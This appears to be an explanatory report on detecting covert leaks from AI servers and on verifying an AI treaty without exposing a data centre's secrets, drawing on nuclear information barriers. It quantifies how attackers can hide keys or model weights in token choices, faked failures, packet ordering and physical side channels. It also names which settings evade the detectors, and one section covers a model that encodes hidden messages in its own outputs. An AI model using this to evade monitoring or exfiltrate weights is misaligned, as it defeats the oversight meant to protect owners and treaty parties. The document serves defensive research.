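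The November 2025 scheme left open how to combine many token scores into one decision. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a detector that updates its evidence after each answer and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

With four open models, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so the detector checks how close the two leading tokens were at each mismatch instead of only counting mismatches. Mismatches between honest machines occurred at roughly 10 to 40% of the closest ties but at fewer than 0.1% of positions with the widest gaps.

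The detector works like a gambler betting that the server is dishonest:

1. While the owner still trusts the server, 125 honest answers set seven thresholds for the gap. Another 125 show how often an honest answer contains a mismatch wider than each threshold.
2. For each threshold, the detector calculates a cautious upper limit q on that honest rate.
3. It starts with evidence of 1 and, after each new answer, multiplies it by 1 + λ(A − q). A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch wider than the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier answers.
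4. It averages the evidence for the seven thresholds and raises the alarm if the average reaches 200.

If the server is honest, A is 1 no more often than q, so on average the bets don't make money. A gambler who starts with $1 and never has favourable odds has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching $200. There is also up to a 0.5% chance that the honest answers gave too low a value of q, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%.

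Even if none of the 125 honest answers contains a wide mismatch, the cautious limit q is still 5.6%. At the largest permitted bet, an answer with a wide mismatch then multiplies the evidence by about 9.4, and an answer without one halves it. Several wide mismatches close together can therefore trigger the alarm, but an occasional one can't. With more honest answers, the detector could set a lower q for rare events and react faster.

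Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested it on streams of 250 answers, with 1,000 streams for each model and type of attack. The first attacker didn't know the seed, so its changes often fell where the gap was wide. The second knew the seed and could limit its changes to near-ties.

| Model | Leak without the seed (bits per token) | Median answers before the alarm | Highest leak tested with the seed (bits per token) | Streams caught at that leak |
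|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The detector caught every stream from the attacker who lacked the seed and never raised a false alarm. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used the three-tier rule as an alarm triggered by the first dangerous token. It caught none of these attacks and flagged every honest stream. The attacker's tokens were always among the model's most likely choices, so the rule classified them as suspicious at worst. Honest sampling sometimes calls for an unlikely token, and the rule can classify a disagreement there as dangerous.

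The limit of 0.085 bits per token holds only if the owner also acts when suspicious tokens become too common. The designers calculated it for Qwen3-30B-A3B in settings where under 0.5% of tokens were suspicious. An attack can produce many more suspicious tokens, each leaking up to 3 bits. The attacker without the seed leaked an estimated 0.120 bits per token from the same model.

In the tests against the attacker who had the seed, the immediate alarm flagged 98.4% of the honest Llama streams. We would expect this if about 4 of the 250 honest answers in a stream contained a dangerous token, or roughly one token in 13,000. That is close to the 0.01% false-positive rate that the scheme's designers reported. At ten times that rate, the alarm would have flagged practically every honest stream.

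Against the attacker with the seed, the new detector worked less well on noisier models. It caught every Qwen3-32B stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token, but none of the Qwen3-30B-A3B streams that leaked 0.030. Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. Both had about three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two models, including more at wide gaps, which made the attacker's mismatches harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that small rounding differences may change which part of the network handles a token, but four models are too few to show that the design causes the extra mismatches.

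The streams were random reshufflings of the same 250 answers, so they give little evidence of how results would vary with other prompts. The guarantee also requires future prompts to resemble those used to set the thresholds. If an intruder was already altering answers when the thresholds were set, the detector would treat the leak as normal.

In both tested attacks, the accomplice needed the probabilities of the most likely tokens as well as the text. Some leading AI services don't return these probabilities. Withholding them would block both attacks, though in principle an attacker could still leak information more slowly through the text alone.

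### Keys and weights at the same leak rate

The table below shows how many tokens an attacker needs to leak a 256-bit key and to leak one terabyte (8 trillion bits) of model weights. The last column assumes that the service generates a trillion tokens a day and that an accomplice collects all of them.

| Leak per token | Tokens for a 256-bit key | Tokens for a 1-terabyte model | Time to leak the model |
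|---|---|---|---|
| 17 bits (theoretical maximum) | 16 | 470 billion | 11 hours |
| 1.5 bits (fluent text, no replay) | 171 | 5.3 trillion | 5 days |
| 0.085 bits (three-tier limit) | 3,000 | 94 trillion | 94 days |
| 0.03 bits (missed by the new detector) | 8,500 | 270 trillion (2.7 × 10¹⁴) | 267 days |

At 0.03 bits per token, the model is fairly safe. Collecting every answer from a large service would be very hard, and an accomplice who received a billion tokens a day would need about 730 years to receive the whole model. But 17 answers of 500 tokens are enough to leak the key, and one customer could request those in a few minutes. Moskowitz and Kang proposed their small message criterion for short secrets like this.

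An alarm can come too late to stop the theft of a key. The attacker without the seed had leaked an estimated 130 to 740 bits by the time of the median alarm, depending on the model and assuming its answers were as long as the honest ones. That was enough for a 128-bit key on all four models and a 256-bit key on three. The alarm is still useful because an owner who knows about the theft can replace the key, which isn't possible with data such as a patient's medical history.

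Checking only a sample of answers widens the difference between protecting a whole model and protecting a key. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, replaying about 460 at random gives a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The scheme's designers estimate that one verification chip could be enough for 200,000 chips serving users. Sampling works against the theft of a whole model, which takes a huge number of answers. But if the verifier replays one answer in 1,000, the chance that it replays any of the 17 that carry a key is 1.7%. To protect keys, the verifier would have to check every answer before releasing it, and users would have to wait.

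### Making the machines agree exactly

If the server and the verifier always compute bit-identical logits, each position has exactly one acceptable token, so an attacker can send log₂ 1 = 0 bits through the choice of tokens in a replayed answer. A single mismatch is then enough to raise the alarm, and the verifier needs no thresholds or honest samples to learn from.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab showed how to reproduce a model's outputs exactly on fixed hardware by rewriting the basic calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order. The early versions were slow, but the team behind SGLang, a program for serving language models, reduced the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *CoRun* (2026) reports that such calculations could still cut a server's throughput by up to 74%.

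Newer systems avoid much of this slowdown. CoRun pads batches to a standard size, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size for each deployment so that the standard calculations always run the same way. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps most of the fast calculations but stops the server from switching between them as the load changes. On two large models, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a normal server, while the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

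Those timings are for answers without random sampling, but replay verification also has to work with seeded sampling. In a second test on three models, Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers this way and replayed them in different batches. All 512 matched exactly, including when the model processed the finished text in one pass, as a verifier would. The server's output was 8 to 16% lower than normal. SGLang's deterministic mode failed a similar test whenever another request in the batch used different sampling settings.

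Detent's guarantee holds only when both machines use the same model, software, hardware and settings. A company that owns both machines can arrange this, but an outside overseer may have different chips or may not trust the company's software. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary when the hardware varies.

Even when replay reproduces outputs exactly, the verifier can't check answers it doesn't replay, and it needs a separate defence against leaks through timing. The server can also refuse to answer or fake a crash, which lets it leak at least one bit per request unless someone checks those failures too.

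### When the model is the sender

Replay can confirm that the served text is what the model would have written, but it can't detect a hidden message if the model itself has learned to encode one in its choice of words. The trusted copy will produce the same words, so every token will match. Making the machines agree exactly doesn't help, because the hidden message is part of the correct output.

A cap on the length of the output limits how much either kind of sender can leak. Rinberg and colleagues tested an extreme version in which a powerful model gives only yes-or-no answers. A smaller model drafts an answer to a problem, asks the powerful model ten questions about the draft, then revises it and sends it to the user. Whoever controls the powerful model, it releases ten bits per problem.

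The small model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the powerful one Claude Opus 4.5. On problems that only the stronger models had solved, the ten answers helped Haiku solve 23–72% on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. Much of the gain came from asking the questions rather than from Opus's answers. In a set of school maths problems, Haiku solved 23% of these problems with Opus's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the figures were 7.9% and 6.5%. Opus also saw the correct solution while answering, which it wouldn't in real use.

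At the three-tier limit, a full answer of 500 tokens can leak about 42 bits, about four times the ten bits that the ten yes-or-no answers can leak. Replay therefore gives similar protection against a compromised server without making the answers worse, provided its assumptions hold. If the owner doesn't trust the model itself, replay gives no protection, but the ten-bit cap still holds.

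## Checking an AI treaty without exposing the data centre's secrets

Replay verification is easiest when one company owns both the server and the machine that checks it. Under a treaty between rival states, inspectors from one state would have to check a data centre that the other owns and guards. They would need to find out whether it had done any undeclared work, such as training a forbidden model. The host would want them to learn nothing else about its customers, models or research.

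Information could leak in two directions. The inspectors' equipment could pass the host's secrets to the inspectors, so the host needs to limit what the equipment can send. The host could also hide the results of secret work in the data centre's ordinary traffic to get them to its own staff, so the inspectors need to limit what that traffic can carry. No AI treaty of this kind exists, but nuclear scientists have worked on the first problem since around 1990.

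### Red and green lights for nuclear warheads

Inspectors who monitor the dismantling of warheads want evidence that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Measuring the radiation it emits could provide that evidence, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how much nuclear material the warhead contains and how it is arranged. An information barrier is a shielded device that takes the measurement, keeps the data inside, and shows the inspectors only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

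Each result carries at most one bit, and can reveal less if the inspected party is honest. One US device checked whether an object contained at least 500 grams of plutonium. The US had already disclosed that all its plutonium weapon cores contain at least that much, so a green light added nothing to what inspectors knew about the design. A treaty has to fix the thresholds, or inspectors could find the exact mass by repeating the test with new thresholds, halving the possible range each time.

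US laboratories showed this device to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in August 2000 (White, 2012, *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*). It ran six tests in about an hour. The Americans first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the barrier open, to show that the device worked. They then closed the barrier and measured a component of a real nuclear weapon. Afterwards, they let the Russians choose one of the samples to measure again with the barrier closed, to show that the lights gave consistent results. They also showed that the device shut itself down if anyone tried to breach it.

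An information barrier needs two separate approvals. The host certifies that the device doesn't reveal secrets, and the inspectors authenticate it, which means they satisfy themselves that its lights reflect a real measurement.

| Device | How its builders tested or showed it | Host's certification | Inspectors' authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US prototype, 1999 | Demonstration at Los Alamos | No | No |
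| US device, 2000 | Unclassified plutonium and a weapon component | Yes | No, but the US wrote documents to support it |
| Russian device (AVNG), 2009 | Demonstration to US and Russian experts at Sarov | Yes, for the Russian site | Not reported, but the design included features to help |
| British–Norwegian device, 2012–2014 | Plutonium samples | Research tool only | Research tool only |

Princeton researcher Alex Glaser explains the inspectors' doubts in the university's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019). Russian inspectors who visited the US in the early 2000s saw only a green light, and one remarked that this proved the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery.

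A host could secretly build in a switch that forces a pass, present a fake warhead, and keep the real one. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009) calls this the hidden switch problem. The barrier that protects the host's secrets would also hide the switch.

US and Russian scientists proposed two remedies. MacArthur, Langner and colleagues concede in *The Attribute Measurement Technique* that lights alone give inspectors little more confidence than a closed box. They recommend an open mode, in which inspectors can examine the equipment and all its data while it measures something unclassified. The measuring electronics must receive no signal that differs between the open and closed modes, or they could be designed to give false results only when the barrier is closed. The other remedy is joint design, in which each side builds a device from the same plans and both check that the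 two copies behave identically.

Britain and Norway began a joint design in 2007. According to Hoibraten (2011), each country built a prototype, and they practised on radioactive cobalt instead of weapons material. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that a later version measured plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. The team wrote its software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in assembly code, to find out which version was easier to authenticate.

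A practice inspection in 2010 showed that inspectors need more than a good measuring device to trust a measurement. The hosts wouldn't describe how the warhead container was built and gave little information about the building, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the hosts could fake a measurement.

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, conclude that thirty years of research had produced no radiation-measuring device that satisfied both sides at once, and they blame complicated electronics. One US system ran Windows XP, which made it easier to build but harder to authenticate. Their own prototype uses a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors, few enough for both sides to check. The processor also dates from a time when nobody would have thought of sabotaging it to interfere with weapons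 inspections.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with no processors. It has about 500 simple electronic parts, only 15 of which handle the raw signal. The device shows a neutron count instead of a pass or fail, and a count in the thousands can carry more than ten bits of information. The team therefore places a foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so that inspectors can compare two objects without working out what either contains. The tests used uranium plates, not warheads, and how to authenticate the detector and cables remains unsolved.

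Another option is to never record the secret. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a way to compare an object with a reference warhead without measuring the sensitive information, so there is none to protect afterwards.

US–Russian treaties mostly avoided the problem by verifying the destruction of missiles and bombers instead of warheads. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. Inspectors have therefore never used information barriers in a real treaty inspection, where one side might have a strong reason to cheat.

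### How the Secure Gateway Device works

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that records a fingerprint of everything entering or leaving an AI data centre. Given the weaknesses of enclaves, they designed it so that the two sides never have to trust the same processor. It works in seven steps:

1. Every data link between the data centre and the outside world passes through the device.
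2. Two random-number generators, one from each side, jointly produce a supply of random numbers.
3. The device rewrites the parts of each packet's header in which the host could hide information.
4. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
5. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the contents of each group of packets and sends it to the inspector.
6. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, gives the host a copy of everything on the inspector's link.
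7. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the host has to send the matching data to a separate checking facility.

Headers can carry hidden information because they contain arbitrary numbers. When a computer opens a connection, it typically picks a "port" from about 28,000 possible values, and that choice can encode nearly 15 bits. A fixed rule for choosing these numbers would prevent this, but it would also make some of them predictable enough for outsiders to hijack connections. The numbers therefore have to be random, and neither side can be allowed to choose them.

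To generate these values, each side's machine first commits to a number. Both machines then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit, writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If either number is truly random, so is the result. Both sides watch the device's output through splitters to check that it uses the agreed values.

The fixed schedule limits leaks through timing, but the host could still leak information through the number and order of packets. In 10 milliseconds, a link running at 100 gigabits per second can send up to 625,000 small packets. By choosing how many to send, the host could convey about 19 bits in that time, or 1,900 bits per second. The order of the packets could carry far more. If each packet belonged to a different connection, there would be 625,000 factorial possible orders, enough to carry about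 1.1 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore also fix the order of the connections and the number of packets each one sends. The host could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

The inspector's hash processor sees the unencrypted traffic, so the host needs to know that only hashes come out. The host computes the same hashes from the copy of the traffic it gets from the splitter, and compares them with the processor's output. Each group of packets has exactly one correct hash, so the processor can't encode other information in a correct hash. The host also controls a component that releases the hashes at set times, so the processor can't signal through timing either. The inspector has a splitter after that component to check that the host hasn't altered the hashes.

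### What a hash proves and when it leaks

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or some 50 quadrillion years on a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second. Once the inspector has a record's hash, the host can't substitute a different record.

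*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a cryptographic system for exchanging data about warheads and tracking them, to be used alongside other forms of inspection. A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed since the state committed to it, but not that the record was true, so a state could commit to a false list of warheads. The gateway avoids this weakness because it computes the hashes from the traffic itself.

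Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but an inspector can guess the data, hash the guess and see whether it matches. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the inspector could hash every token in advance and read the entire output from a table. More tokens per hash make this harder. At 200 trillion hashes a second, a chip can try 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, that covers every plausible sequence of up to

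log₁₀₀₀(5.2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 6.9 tokens

Cankaya and colleagues suggest using either at least ten tokens per message, which would take the same chip about 160 million years, or one hash for every 100 packets. An unpredictable timestamp in each message would also help.

These calculations assume that the inspector must try nearly every plausible sentence. If a service often sends the same standard refusal, or the inspector already has a copy of a document and wants to know whether the data centre sent it, one guess may be enough. Cryptographers usually prevent such guessing by hashing each record together with a secret random number. The inspector could also infer how busy the data centre is from the rate at which hashes arrive.

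### Random audits

The inspector doesn't need to check every hash. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector picks k at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%. The total number of records doesn't matter, so 3,200 checks work for a data centre of any size.

Sampling is unlikely to catch a small number of false records, as with the theft of an encryption key through model outputs. If the host hides a secret in 20 records out of a billion, 3,200 checks have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of finding one. The inspector would need about 160 million checks for a 96% chance.

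The host has to keep the original data for as long as the treaty requires. For 100,000 processors sending one token per message, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year's data would fill 1,260 petabytes, requiring about €22.5 million of hard drives. That is under 1% of the cost of the data centre, and less wasteful formats would need much less storage.

The checking facility, which is not part of the design, would rerun the selected work, compare the results with the hashes, and test whether the work was allowed, without showing the data to the inspector. Cankaya and colleagues point to a proposed facility that relies on attestation, which would again require a trusted processor. They also suggest replaying the work on hardware identical to the host's and using similar taps to control what leaves.

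### How much the host could still smuggle out

The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues take the limit of about 0.1 bits per token that replay verification allows and apply it to a data centre with 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens per second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At 40 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model would take 2.3 days to leak out. This estimate assumes that every processor runs at full capacity and that the host controls all the answers. The second assumption is reasonable here because the host runs the service and, unlike an outside thief, could copy its own traffic after it passed the gateway. Exact replay could nearly close this leak if the host recorded details such as how it grouped requests into batches.

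Faked failures would leak much less. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 processors had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 processor-hours. At that rate, 200,000 processors would have 96 failures a day. If the host chooses where to break off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, each failure can carry log₂ 8,000 ≈ 13 bits, for a total of about 1,250 bits a day.

That figure may be too low, because it leaves out the choice of which answer fails. If the host's staff outside are receiving 1,000 answers at the time, that choice adds 10 bits per failure and brings the total to about 2,200 bits a day. The inspector could look for suspicious failure rates in the records, or have the gateway add fake failures to mask the signal.

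Nobody has built the complete device. A software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, about 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link, but similar equipment for rewriting headers already works at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers several months, and they want security specialists to attack it. The design doesn't limit information flowing into the data centre, so the host could disguise instructions for secret work as customers' prompts.

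### Radio, sound and power cables

The gateway is useless if data can leave by another route. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the possibilities for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Researchers have already achieved high rates over short distances:

| Route | Rate (bits per second) | Conditions |
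|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 100,000 | Through 15 cm of concrete |
| Ultrasound through air | 800,000 | Purpose-built transmitter, 0.7 m away |
| Vibration through metal | 17.4 million | Purpose-built transmitter, 6.35 cm of steel |
| Power cable | 1,000 | Software alone, by varying the processor's power use |

The defence relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the capacity of a noisy physical channel:

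C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's. If a power cable's filter lets through 10,000 hertz and the signal is as strong as the noise, the cable can carry 10,000 bits per second. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the cable can carry about 66,600. A group of eight server racks might have 64 such cables.

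To reduce C, inspectors can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and add noise with jammers. Limiting a radio channel one billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits per second requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies, but this is hard to match for AI racks because they need openings for air, power and optical fibres. The jamming noise comes from the inspectors' own equipment, so the host can't predict it and cancel it out. The inspectors can subtract it from what their sensors pick up and listen for hidden signals.

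The example defence puts each group of eight racks in a sheet-metal enclosure with jammers, sensors and power filters. Gaps between the racks block vibration, and the cooling water falls through open air at one point so that it can't conduct sound. Inspectors would also make surprise visits and take some of the servers apart.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks. This excludes the cost of guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks could destroy up to $40 million of hardware, which is what the parts for at least 260 groups would cost.

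The low price depends on tolerating a leak of a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take more than three and a half years to leak out. That rate is also far too slow for separate groups of machines to train a model together in the usual way, although, according to the same post, other training methods can work with much less communication. A host that wants to stay in the treaty must avoid being caught cheating even once, so every extra sensor or inspection adds to its risk.

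The figure of three and a half years assumes that the whole data centre leaks 5 kilobits per second, but the example defence encloses each group of racks separately. With 72 processors per rack, 200,000 processors would fill about 350 groups. If each group could leak 5 kilobits per second outside the building, the total would be about 1.7 megabits per second, and the whole model would leak out in under four days. The inspectors would therefore also need a limit for the whole building.

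The sensors could also expose the host's secrets. An antenna pointed at a server may pick up the same stray signals that spies use to read data from computers, so the sensors might need an information barrier of their own.

The defence comes from a three-week study, and nobody has built or attacked a prototype. The post recommends doing both before any state relies on the defence. It also describes the price of the power filters as uncertain.

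### Short results and spare computing time

Even if all these limits hold, short messages can get out, as they could under the Orange Book's thresholds. The table compares both proposals' estimates, using 1,250 bits a day for faked failures.

| What the host wants to get out | Model outputs (40 megabits per second) | Physical side channels (5 kilobits per second) | Faked failures (1,250 bits per day) |
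|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 6 microseconds | 0.05 seconds | 5 hours |
| 10-kilobyte computer program | 2 milliseconds | 16 seconds | 2 months |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 4 hours | 3.5 years | 1.2 million years |

A tool for breaking into a rival's computers could fit in 10 kilobytes. The results of AI research can be even shorter. Suppose a state secretly tests 1,000 ways of training a model, and its staff outside the data centre already have the list. Telling them which one works best takes only log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, which a single faked failure could carry.

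A limit of a few kilobits per second may therefore be enough for a treaty that aims to stop states from removing large models or linking data centres for secret training. But it gives almost no protection against secret research, hacking or military planning whose results fit in a short message. Cankaya and colleagues accept that blocking every bit is probably impossible, and they leave harmful work with very small outputs for future study.

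To stop that kind of work, inspectors would have to detect the computing itself. They could tap the links between processors inside the data centre and check that the declared work accounts for all the processors' time. The check would have to be very precise, because if it missed 0.1% of the time in a data centre with 200,000 processors, the host could secretly run the equivalent of 200 processors all year.
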